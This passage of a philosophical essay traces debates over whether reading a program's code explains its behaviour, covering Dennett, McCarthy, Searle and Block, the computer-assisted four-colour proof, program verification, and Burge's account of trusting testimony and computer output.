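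This is weaker evidence against Weizenbaum than it looks, because the explanation said that Neo "understands language" and could decode emotions. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, mostly avoided this problem. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups combined. The machine video, which explained how the models generate text, did not lower it. Ratings for emotions were already too low to fall much, but ratings for capacities such as reasoning and remembering averaged about 4.5 and could have fallen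 much further. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, likewise found that whether a news story used computational or human-like metaphors had no effect among 529 people.

Telling people outright that a machine has no mind may work better. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which eight- and nine-year-olds treated a robot less like a person after learning that it lacked intelligence and social understanding. But the children were told the conclusion, not given an explanation of the mechanism from which they could infer it. Nobody in any of these studies inspected a program, and a five-minute video about a language model gives viewers far less understanding of each procedure than Weizenbaum's readers could get of ELIZA.

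People may go on talking about a program's beliefs without good reason. Hardly anyone now argues that ELIZA had a mind. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) assessed the evidence that ELIZA was conscious from several theoretical standpoints, starting from a probability of one in six, and every standpoint lowered it to 3% or less. The more serious challenge to step 4 came from programs that did something difficult.

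### Dennett's three stances

A chess computer was the main example in Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*. He described three strategies, or "stances", that an opponent could use to predict its next move:

| Stance | How to predict the move | What can spoil the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Trace the electrical energy through the machine, using the laws of nature | Missing facts about the machine's physical state |
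| Design | Follow the instructions of the program | A breakdown, such as a faulty circuit |
| Intentional | Work out the most rational move, given the machine's goals and information | A breakdown, a flaw in the program, or an opponent who can't find the best move |

Predicting what a program will do by reading its code belongs to the design stance. Dennett thought this had become impractical for the best chess computers of 1971, which were too complex for even their designers to predict that way. The physical stance would work in principle, but would be a "pointless and herculean labor". The intentional stance is often easy to use. A player who carelessly leaves a queen where a pawn can safely take it can expect the computer to take it, without having seen the code.

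Dennett's definition of an intentional system requires only that talk of beliefs and desires be useful, and he did not conclude that the computer really has beliefs. He was happy for sceptics to speak of "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" instead, since the predictions would be the same. The choice of stance depends on the task. Someone might use the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

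This is a good argument against step 4 for prediction, but it is less clear that it works for explanation. Once the computer has moved, a patient person could trace the run that produced the move. A defender of inspection could then say that this trace is the real explanation and that talk of goals is only a quick substitute.

The intentional stance also has difficulty with mistakes, because it assumes rationality. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over two cents too little in change. Most customers would assume that he is bad at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat them. Stich argues that Dennett's idealised notion of belief does not allow this explanation, because an ideally rational system would not get its sums wrong.

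### The queen that came out early

In Dennett's best-known example, a rival designer said that a chess program seemed to think it should get its queen out early, and added that one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Looking for the program's most rational move would not have revealed this bad habit, which the designer had presumably noticed by watching the program play. The remark was useful even though nothing written in the program corresponded to it.

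Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked where such a habit could come from. It would be uninteresting if the program simply wrote down the goal of moving its queen while it was running. He described several ways in which the habit could arise without any such record:

- The program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move for the others. It also favours aggressive moves, because the programmer was thinking of the later stages of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects them and reaches the queen too soon.
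- The program follows poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until only a queen move will protect the program's knights. Bringing out the queen is then really the opponents' goal.
- The program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The machine carries this out, but never stores it as a statement that it could reason about. (This fits Dennett's description less well, since the instruction is there in the code.)

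Cummins denied that in any of these cases the machine believes it should move its queen early. He held that a belief must at least be a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in the light of evidence. The machine's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting this condition, but an instruction it merely carries out does not, any more than a rubber band believes it should stretch when someone pulls it.

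But he also held that a system can have information that it does not store explicitly, and that this information is essential to explaining what the system does. For example, a program that finds faults in circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, although its memory contains no record of this. Some of the information may lie outside the machine. The directions "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" lead to a particular house without including its address. Someone with two such sets of directions could tell whether they led to the same house only by following them or using a map.

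This limits what a reader can learn from a program's code alone. If the habit came from the way good opponents respond, someone who studied only the code might never discover it. But inspecting the code can distinguish between cases that fit the same remark about the queen. A program whose tactics let opponents draw out its queen might keep it at home against a beginner, while one with an instruction to bring the queen out would do so against anybody. The two programs would also need different repairs. The remark is enough for an opponent. A programmer who wants to fix the fault can use the remark to decide which habit to look for, but also needs the code.

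### McCarthy's six reasons

John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, granted the defender of inspection almost everything. McCarthy, a founder of AI research, imagined a program for which we have complete listings. We could find out what it would do in any environment by simulating the two together, "without having to deal with any concept of belief". He then gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway:

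1. Even people who have the program usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and what they do know about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or may require facts about the environment that nobody has. A prediction from beliefs may not need a computer at all.
3. Ascribing beliefs may lead to general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could provide.
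4. The program's beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than its listing.
5. The beliefs and goals are probably close to the structure that the designer had in mind, which makes it easier to find and correct faults.
6. The difference between two programs may be best expressed as a difference in their beliefs.

McCarthy remarked that all six reasons are about limits on our ability to gain knowledge, make predictions and generalise. We can test this by imagining an inspector who takes in any listing at a glance, observes every state of the machine and its surroundings, and finishes any finite simulation instantly. The first, second and fourth reasons would not apply to this inspector, who would have no trouble with hidden states, slow simulations or confusing listings.

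Simulation cannot always establish general statements about a program. Suppose an airline's reservation program never sells a seat that it has recorded as taken. There is no limit to the number of requests it might receive, so even the inspector could not establish this by running simulations. A proof from the program's text could establish it, as with Euclid's algorithm, and would not have to mention beliefs. McCarthy was right that simulation leaves something out, but for a single program, a proof may supply it.

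Beliefs are harder to avoid in general statements about many programs. Two chess programs by different programmers may have no line of code in common, and a proof about one establishes nothing about the other. Yet a decent program that wants to win and believes it can safely take a queen will usually take it. An inspector could confirm this for one program after another, but would still need a way to describe what they had in common. Similarly, a full list of the differences between two programs in different languages would be enormous, while the only difference that mattered might be that one believes a certain flight is full.

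Finding faults also requires information that isn't in the program's listing. McCarthy described a repairer who works out that a program has a false belief, then reads only enough of the code to see how the program represents that belief and what caused it. But a record that a flight is full is false only if it is about a particular flight and that flight has free seats. To check this, the inspector would have to examine the airline as well as the program, and probably also what the designers meant the record to stand for. McCarthy doubted that any general formula could identify beliefs from a machine's structure. He suggested judging a proposed set of beliefs as a whole, by whether it matches our idea of what that machine would believe in its surroundings.

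McCarthy set a low standard for having beliefs, and thought that even a thermostat could meet it. He also admitted that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically necessary, even for people, and that descriptions in terms of beliefs are incomplete. Someone who knows what a person believes and wants still can't fully predict what that person will do, whereas a programmer can ignore a computer's circuits because the program fully determines the result as long as the circuits work. On McCarthy's account, talk of beliefs adds to what a program listing provides but can't replace it.

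His paper also suggests an answer to Weizenbaum, which is that finding only procedures in a program's code doesn't prove that a description in other terms is false. In his example, a skier falls, and one instructor says that he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, while another blames the way he distributed his weight. After watching a film, they agree that the first was right, using a rough theory of skiing and without calculating the motion of every part of the skier's body. McCarthy thought that terms like "deliberate action" also have a definite meaning within an approximate theory, and may seem to vanish when someone examines the details too closely.

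### What a perfect predictor might miss

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett went on to argue that even a perfect predictor could miss a real pattern. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, having predicted every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. They would still miss the pattern if they failed to see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and that the effect on the market would have been the same.

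In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data uses the pattern and is shorter than a list of every item. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. A "glider" is a group of five "on" squares that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. Anyone who knows this can tell that an undisturbed glider will have moved 100 squares diagonally after 400 steps, without calculating the state of any square. A computer can be built out of such patterns, and Dennett imagined one that played chess. An observer could predict much of what happened on the grid by thinking about good chess moves.

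Unlike most of McCarthy's reasons, this argument does not depend on the observer's limits. A Martian who knew only the state of each square could correctly explain every event on the grid and still not know what many of those events had in common. But Dennett's test doesn't show that the pattern has to involve beliefs. "Glider" shortens the description of the grid, and "the queen usually comes out early" shortens the description of many games, but neither refers to a mental state. Attributing beliefs and goals is justified only where they summarise behaviour that no other short description covers. That seems plausible for a strong chess program's play in new positions, but much less so for a single bad habit such as bringing the queen out early.

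### The Chinese room

The case so far for ascribing beliefs to programs is that doing so is useful. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle objected that a system could behave exactly as if it understood something without understanding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were claiming by the late 1970s that computers already understood some natural language. Searle's main target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. Searle rejected the claims that it literally understood the stories and that it explained how people understand them.

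Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in, and he can identify the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions and that his responses are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is much like Turing's clerk, who can carry out a calculation without knowing what it is for. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding.

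This supports step 4 for computers. The rules explain every answer, whether or not anyone in the room understands Chinese. Searle did not extend the point to people, because he held that the causal features of the brain produce human understanding.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies. The most common, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be in him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say this doesn't settle the matter, because his brain might then support a second train of thought that he was unaware of.

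Another reply supposes that the program imitates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle thought that this would make no difference, because a man could produce the same pattern by opening and closing valves in water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But someone who examined a real Chinese speaker's brain one neuron at a time wouldn't find understanding there either, so failing to find it among the rules can't prove that the whole system lacks it. Searle also needs his claim that brains have causal powers that programs lack, which the story of the room doesn't establish.

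### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine whose inner workings are far less open to dispute. Only finitely many typed conversations could take place in an hour. Suppose a team of programmers writes a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to every possible response to those replies, and so on until the replies cover an hour of conversation. The machine stores them all in a huge table. During a conversation, it finds the entry that matches everything typed so far and prints the reply stored there.

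This machine would show every sign of intelligence in an hour's conversation. Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster, and anyone who looked inside would probably agree. If he is right, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so inspecting it can show that it isn't intelligent even when its behaviour suggests that it is. This is hard to accept on Dennett's view. Stich reports Dennett's example of a robot called Sally that behaves just like a woman called Mary but runs a program that works quite differently from Mary's mind. Dennett held that ascribing Mary's beliefs to Sally would predict Sally's actions as well as it predicts Mary's, and that it implies nothing about the design of either. By the same reasoning, someone could usefully ascribe beliefs to Block's machine during the hour.

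One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations 100 words long, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in behaving in certain ways. The objection does show that behaviour can still be good evidence. Any machine small enough to build would have to do something cleverer than look up whole conversations, so we could learn a good deal about what was happening inside it from a long, varied conversation, though we might not from a short one, as ELIZA's users found.

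Critics also said that the machine's replies do show the intelligence of the people who wrote them, and Block agreed. The table explains why the machine printed a particular reply, but the reply is sensible because one of the programmers understood the conversation so far and thought of a good answer.

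## Whether a computer's work can be checked as a proof is (1976–1989)

The third step of the argument is that a reader can accept and explain a program's outputs by checking the program. Little depended on whether anyone accepted the outputs of ELIZA or a chess program. But in 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that relied on 1,200 hours of computing. Anyone who accepted the theorem because of their work was also accepting the computers' output.

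The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. In 1852, Francis Guthrie asked whether this was true.

### How the four-colour proof works

If the theorem is false, some maps need five colours, and at least one of these has the fewest countries possible. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map cannot exist, using two ideas from Alfred Kempe's attempted proof of 1879. Both ideas concern configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring countries. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is *reducible* if the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain it. An unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the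 theorem, because the smallest map would have to contain one of them, but reducibility rules out each one.

Kempe's own set had four members, which were countries with two, three, four and five neighbours. Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains why the set is unavoidable. Mathematicians need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner. Each country with *k* neighbours gets a charge of 6 − *k*, so a country with five neighbours has a charge of 1 and one with eight has a charge of −2. Euler's formula, which links the numbers of countries, borders and corners, implies that the charges on the map add up to 12. Since the total is positive, at least one country has a positive charge and therefore fewer than six neighbours.

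A country with three neighbours is reducible. If we shrink it to a point, the remaining map has one fewer country, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of the four colours, which leaves one for the missing country.

Four neighbours might use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order. If no chain of red and green countries links the red neighbour to the green one, we can exchange red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries that contains the red neighbour. That neighbour turns green, and red becomes available. If there is such a chain, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so exchanging blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side of the chain makes blue available.

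Kempe thought he could deal with five neighbours by making two exchanges at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that this does not always work.

Appel and Haken repaired the faulty case with a far larger unavoidable set. They used fixed rules to move charge from countries with five neighbours to countries with more than six, and listed the arrangements in which some country could still end up with a positive charge. Moving charge does not change the total of 12, so every map that lacks Kempe's easier cases must contain one of these arrangements. They did the final version of this work by hand, using 487 rules and examining about 10,000 neighbourhoods.

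The computers had to show that each configuration in the set was reducible. A small example is the Birkhoff diamond, which is four countries, each with five neighbours, surrounded by a ring of six others. Wilson reports that there are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen leave suitable colours for the diamond without any changes, and the other 15 do so after exchanges like the ones above. A patient reader can check 31 cases, but some configurations in the proof had a ring of 14 countries, which has 199,291 colourings, although a shortcut reduced the number to check for some configurations.

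The program had to take account of the countries around each configuration, because a configuration that is easy to colour by itself may be impossible to fill in once those countries have their colours. Some philosophers have instead described the program as simply colouring each of 1,834 maps with four colours, which would have proved very little.

The number of configurations also differs between versions. According to Wilson, the first preprint listed 1,936, including repeats, and the proof published in 1977 used 1,482. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) needed only 633, and Georges Gonthier later turned its approach into a proof that a proof checker verified. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) used 2,822 because it avoided the shortcut.

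### The part that people could read

Appel and Haken thought a person could check the charge-moving part in a couple of months. They estimated that checking the computer's output by hand for a single difficult configuration would take about five years of 40-hour weeks. The journal's referees therefore checked the charge-moving part from the complete notes and ran an independent program for the rest. The second program's agreement gave them good reason to accept the output, but they had repeated the computation, as scientists repeat an experiment, rather than checked it as a reader checks a proof.

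*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) quotes Appel's recollection that, at one of the first talks on the result, people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while people under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

The younger listeners had reason to doubt the work done by hand. Paulson (2023) remarks in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that people worried about errors in the code, but nobody seemed bothered about the handwork, much of which was done by Appel's 13-year-old daughter, Laurel. She found about 800 mistakes in the 700 pages, most of them typing errors, and corrected all but fifty herself. The hand-checked part disturbed Robertson and colleagues more than the computer did. They tried to read the original proof in 1993, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own, in which a computer could check both parts.

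Haken was reassured that the mistakes did little damage. They took five days to repair, because a configuration that failed could usually be replaced by others. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, recalls that Haken, a former Siemens engineer, treated the problem more like an engineering project than a delicate proof. One false step can invalidate an ordinary proof, as it did Kempe's, but a reader of this one could reasonably believe the theorem while expecting some of the details to be wrong.

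The proof did much less to explain the theorem. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", since nobody could say why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed. Edward Swart, who had been working on a rival proof, replied that the same complaint would apply to every proof by cases. His reply defends the proof's standing but does not explain why such a set exists. Cook (2026) notes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that there is still no proof that a person can read and understand.

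### Tymoczko's empirical premise

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. In outline, and drawing on the reconstruction by Secco and Pereira, his argument was this:

1. Proofs are convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is formalisable if someone could write it out in a formal logic, and surveyable if a mathematician can look it over and check it.
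2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's work in a lifetime.
3. To fill this gap, mathematicians rely on a premise about the reliability of computers. The evidence for that premise is empirical, like the evidence that a laboratory instrument works.
4. Mathematicians therefore know the theorem only a posteriori, which means that their warrant is partly empirical.

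Tymoczko concluded that the four-color theorem was the first mathematical theorem known partly from experience. He thought mathematics now used experiments and could no longer claim a kind of certainty that natural science lacks.

Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "surveyable" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes for checking every step. They borrow a distinction from a later writer, Bassler, between *local* surveyability, the ability to check each step, and *global* surveyability, the ability to grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Someone who sees why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would settle the question has a global grasp of the four-colour proof, but nobody can check each of its steps. Tymoczko admitted that a complete printout would not be much use to a human mathematician.

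Reading the program is a middle course between reading every step and trusting the machine. A fairly short program can produce a run that nobody could follow, much as a few lines of instructions for Euclid's algorithm can govern any number of divisions. Appel wrote in 1984 that most mathematicians who knew some computing would be satisfied with a copy of the program, a way to check that the inputs were typed in correctly, and some output showing that the program had run to the end. Anyone still worried could write their own program and compare. He called this an "easily replicable proof".

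Appel's suggestion is close to the third step of the argument, but it combines two ways to justify trusting the results. Reading the program gives a reason to expect correct results from any machine that follows it. Comparing its results with another program's gives evidence that the actual results are correct, even to someone who has read neither program.

### What the replies left standing

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of verifying it. A good mathematician's proof, he argued, is not a different kind of proof just because Teller can't follow it. Likewise, if a computer uses ordinary methods of proof, its result is an ordinary proof, whether or not any person can follow it. Teller granted that people may have legitimate worries about errors, but he held that these concern whether the proof is correct and don't show that "proof" has acquired a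 new meaning.

This is a good answer to Tymoczko's claim about the concept of proof, but it does little to answer his claim about knowledge. A correct proof that nobody can check may exist without giving anyone a reason to believe its conclusion, so the reader still needs some other reason.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, instead disputed the supposed novelty, arguing that much of traditional mathematics already depended on evidence that Tymoczko would have to call empirical. They held that calculation is partly empirical whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who applies Euclid's algorithm to 391 and 299 with a pencil gets remainders of 92, 23 and 0. To accept that the answer is 23, they must rely on having copied the 92 correctly and not skipped a line, though this reliance is more obvious in a longer calculation.

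Their reply concedes Tymoczko's main point about the four-colour theorem but makes it unsurprising. It also has the awkward consequence that, if relying on paper and memory makes knowledge empirical, very few theorems of any length are known a priori. One can accept this or, as Tyler Burge did in 1998, deny that relying on a process means using its reliability as a premise.

Knowing the four-colour theorem a posteriori need not make it less certain. Dag Prawitz, whom Secco and Pereira discuss, agreed in 2008 that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but thought that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Swart had made a similar point, noting that people get tired and their attention wanders. Mathematicians have continued to publish computer-assisted proofs. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, observes that since 1976 they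 have allowed proofs to include steps that only a computer can carry out.

### Whether anyone would read a proof about a program

Appel's defence assumes that a reader can tell from the program that it does what it should. Reading the code is often not enough, and Robertson and colleagues conceded that verifying a program is much harder than checking a mathematical proof of the same length. Some computer scientists had complained that Appel and Haken gave no formal proof that their programs were correct. Hoare's method was supposed to make such proofs possible.

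De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs about programs would never have the role in computing that proofs have in mathematics. On their account, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a process that only begins with writing down a proof. Colleagues hear the idea explained, referees read it, and other mathematicians simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This gives them many chances to find errors, and a result becomes easier to believe when it fits well with others.

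A proof that a program is correct usually has no such history. It consists mostly of small, dull details, like the twelve lines Hoare needed to prove one simple equality. Nobody explains it to a friend or uses it to prove something else. If De Millo and colleagues are right, such a proof may satisfy a logician and still lack most of what makes mathematicians trust proofs.

Supporters of program verification answered that the field was young, and that methods that worked for small programs, such as one for finding greatest common divisors, would gradually be extended to large ones. De Millo and colleagues denied that there was any continuous path from small programs to large ones. The specification for a greatest common divisor fits on one line and never changes. A company's billing program has to handle discounts, tax rules and old contracts, so its specification can be very complicated,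 and the company will probably want changes before anyone finishes the proof. De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifying program would never print "VERIFIED" for a real piece of software.

That prediction was wrong, since CompCert, a verified C compiler, is real software. The objection about specifications has held up better, because a compiler's job is more clearly defined than most programs' jobs.

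The history of the four-colour theorem gives mixed support to their account of mathematics. Kempe's proof appeared in a respected journal, and its error went unnoticed for eleven years. Heawood then found the error by reading the proof, and he rescued enough of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Appel and Haken's proof later gained support when mathematicians who had given up reading it reused its method. In both cases mathematicians did more than check steps, but their attention did not guarantee a correct proof.

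The journal printed a group of letters about the paper in November 1979 under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, one of the paper's critics, granted in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* that it had made "some excellent observations" and that verification had quite a few naive supporters. But he complained that it offered readers a choice between those supporters' unrealistic hopes and an engineering approach that ignored verification altogether. Critics have accused the paper of exaggeration ever since. The title of Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach?*, comes from an objection that a colleague of Harry Lewis raised when Lewis chose the paper for a collection of classics.

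Whether or not it is exaggerated, the paper's argument is about people's confidence in a proof about a program. It does not show that such a proof is impossible, or that a person who follows one gains nothing from it.

### Where logic ends and physics begins

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that proving a program meets its specification cannot guarantee what a computer will do, even if many people read the proof and find no fault. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But Fetzer used "program" to mean a causal model of an algorithm, which makes a physical machine behave in certain ways, and he held that logic alone cannot establish how a physical machine will behave.

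The difference shows up even in the simple deduction that a program will leave 5 in location *r* if it puts 2 there and then adds 3. In a simple computer, *r* might be a row of three circuits, each at a high or a low voltage. The pattern low-high-low stands for 2, and a correct addition changes it to high-low-high, which stands for 5. If a stray particle then strikes the middle circuit and raises its voltage, the pattern becomes high-high-high, which stands for 7, and the machine prints 7.

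The deduction contains no mistake, but it began from the meaning of the instructions and included nothing about voltages or particles. To conclude that this computer will print 5, we also need the premise that its circuits will do what the instructions mean, and the evidence for that comes from physics and testing.

Several layers also separate the text that a programmer writes from the circuits that run it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a compiler translates the source text into lower-level code, which a further step turns into operations that a processor can execute. The program that runs may therefore differ from the source that somebody read. People can extend a proof about the source by also proving the compiler correct, and then the design of the chip, but this does not prove that a particular chip works as designed.

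In 1989 ten computer scientists wrote in the journal that had printed Fetzer's article, protesting that he had misrepresented their field. Part of the quarrel was over what "program" means. Hoare treated a program as a text, and a proof can establish that a text meets its specification. But if a program is something that causes a machine to act, a proof about the text can't by itself establish what the machine will do. Supporters of verification could accept Fetzer's point by distinguishing a correct program from a correct computer system, which requires more. Hoare had already conceded the point about machines in 1969.

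Fetzer's conclusion was also narrower than his title suggests. He denied that verification could be a "generally applicable and completely reliable method" of guaranteeing performance. Rice's theorem already rules out any single automatic method that decides correctness for every program, and engineers don't expect complete reliability even from bridges. A proof can still remove mistakes in the program, which matters a great deal because hardware faults are not the usual reason software goes wrong.

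Fetzer asked whether we can use mathematics to know what a machine will do, and Tymoczko asked whether we can learn mathematical truths from a machine. In both cases somebody has to assume that the machine follows its program. Robertson and colleagues admitted that readers of their four-colour proof had to take the compiler and the hardware "on faith". To make this easier to accept, they used two independent programs to check reducibility and compared numerical results along the way. They thought that the same computer error appearing on every run, under every compiler and operating system, was far less likely than a human mistake in the same amount of checking.

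## Trusting an output and proofs that need no trust (1993–2023)

Most people who believe the four-colour theorem trust far more than a compiler and some hardware. They believe it because somebody told them it was true, without having read any of the code or followed any of the charge-moving rules. The argument for inspection starts with a reader who accepts a proof by checking it, but people acquire very little of their knowledge that way, even in mathematics.

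From 1993 the American philosopher Tyler Burge defended the ordinary practice of believing what we are told, and in 1998 he extended the defence to computers. He argued that people may accept a message partly because it indicates a rational source. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued in 2009 that mathematicians want published proofs to convince even readers who don't trust the author. If he is right, the author's mind should make no difference to whether readers accept a proof.

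### A right to believe what one is told

Burge distinguished two kinds of warrant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a person has a *justification* for a belief when they have reasons that support it, such as the premises of an argument. An *entitlement* supports a belief without such reasons. A small child who sees a ball is entitled to believe it is there because her eyesight is working properly and is reliable in the sort of surroundings she lives in. She has this entitlement even though she couldn't state these facts.

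Burge thought that people are entitled in this way to believe one another. Begby, in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays, quotes the rule that Burge called the Acceptance Principle. If someone understands a statement that is presented as true, they may accept it unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge's argument for the principle has three steps:

1. Intelligible speech or writing indicates that there is thought behind it.
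2. Such thought indicates a rational source.
3. A rational source can, in general, be relied on to present the truth.

Burge took all three to be a priori, meaning that they do not depend on how often people have told the truth in the past. Listeners believe what they hear without going through the steps, which are a philosopher's explanation of why they are entitled to believe it.

The third step is the weakest, since a rational person can have good reasons to lie. Stronger reasons for doubt override the principle, but this protects the listener only from liars they have some reason to suspect.

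*Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018) illustrates the view with a mathematician, Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. According to Burge's original account, Rick then knows it a priori too, although he has done no arithmetic. If she had told him that housecats are smaller than koalas, his entitlement to believe her would still have been a priori, but his knowledge would have been empirical, because someone had to observe the animals to learn this.

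### Memory in a long proof

On the account Burge (1993) gives in *Content preservation*, Rick can learn something a priori by listening, odd as that sounds, because his ears only deliver the message. Burge compares this with the role of memory in a long proof. He discusses a passage in which Descartes admits that people who follow a long deduction cannot keep every link in view and only remember having reviewed the links one after another. Burge holds that they still know the conclusion a priori.

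For example, someone who uses Euclid's algorithm on 391 and 299 gets a remainder of 92 and has to remember it for the next division. Memory keeps that result available, along with whatever warrant it had, and in Burge's words "adds no force" of its own. The conclusion loses its support if their memory fails, but they don't need to include "my memory is usually right" as a premise in their reasoning.

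Burge thought speech could do between two people what memory does within one. He also compared hearing a statement to looking at a diagram. Some people may need a drawing to grasp a theorem in geometry, but once they grasp it, their warrant comes from understanding it, not from the drawing. He later imagined creatures whose statements reach one another's brains by a reliable physical route that bypasses the senses. They could understand and believe each other without seeing or hearing anything, which suggested to him that when humans communicate, too, the senses might only deliver the statement.

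The comparisons are weakest where Rick's reasons differ from the other people's. The person doing the division worked out the 92 a moment ago, and the person looking at the diagram now sees why the theorem holds, but Rick has only ever had Sally's word that 65,537 is prime. Burge did not claim that Sally's proof passes into Rick's mind. As Graham explains, Rick's knowledge depends on Sally's warrant as well as his own entitlement.

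### What Burge came to call a mistake

Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, argues that hearing a speaker's words contributes to the warrant for the listener's belief about what was said. On her reading, Burge denied this because he thought that a perception can support a belief in only two ways. Either the person can retrace, by reflection, how they got from the perception to the belief, or the two are about the same things. Listeners usually can't retrace how they got from sounds to meaning, and their perceptions are about words while their beliefs are about what the speaker said.

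Malmgren replies with the case of a professor's three-year-old daughter, who sees that the lights are on in his office and comes to believe that he is there. She does not see him, and she could not spell out any reasoning that connects the lights to his being there. Yet seeing the lights is part of what makes her belief reasonable. Hearing words could support a belief in the same way.

Graham answers that Burge never required a perception and a belief to be about the same things, and that Malmgren neglects Burge's comparisons with memory and diagrams. Graham may be right about Burge, but the example still shows that "hearing contributes nothing" doesn't follow from "we hear words and understand meanings".

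Another of her objections seems harder to avoid. In the version in *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (Malmgren 2013), Max says that Bettie likes chocolate cake, and a listener believes it. The listener believes this at least partly because they believe that Max said it, and nobody can know a priori what Max said.

Burge eventually withdrew the claim that testimony could give purely a priori warrant, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he came to regard it as a large mistake. He had noticed that people can misidentify the words someone used and still be warranted in believing the message, and had inferred that the warrant did not depend on perceiving the words. He later decided that such mistakes are harmless only because people can presume that their perception is nearly always reliable. The bare fact that somebody said something is therefore part of the listener's warrant,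 and only the senses can establish that fact.

According to the encyclopedia, none of Burge's critics had found this problem. Begby finds it peculiar that Burge presented the point as new, since Malmgren had explored it in detail. Both could be right, because Malmgren had argued for the same conclusion without identifying the problem with that particular inference. Burge kept the Acceptance Principle and still held that listeners are entitled to believe what they are told without inferring it from anything. He also thought the empirical part of their warrant is often not very important.

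### Whose word a printout is

Burge applied his account to computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). As Duede and Davey summarise the argument, Appel and Haken acquired a priori knowledge of the four-colour theorem from their program because it automated forms of reasoning that mathematicians already used. Tymoczko had said that such knowledge depends on an empirical premise that computers are reliable. If a computer is like memory in a long proof, it has to work properly, but the knowledge does not depend on a premise that it does.

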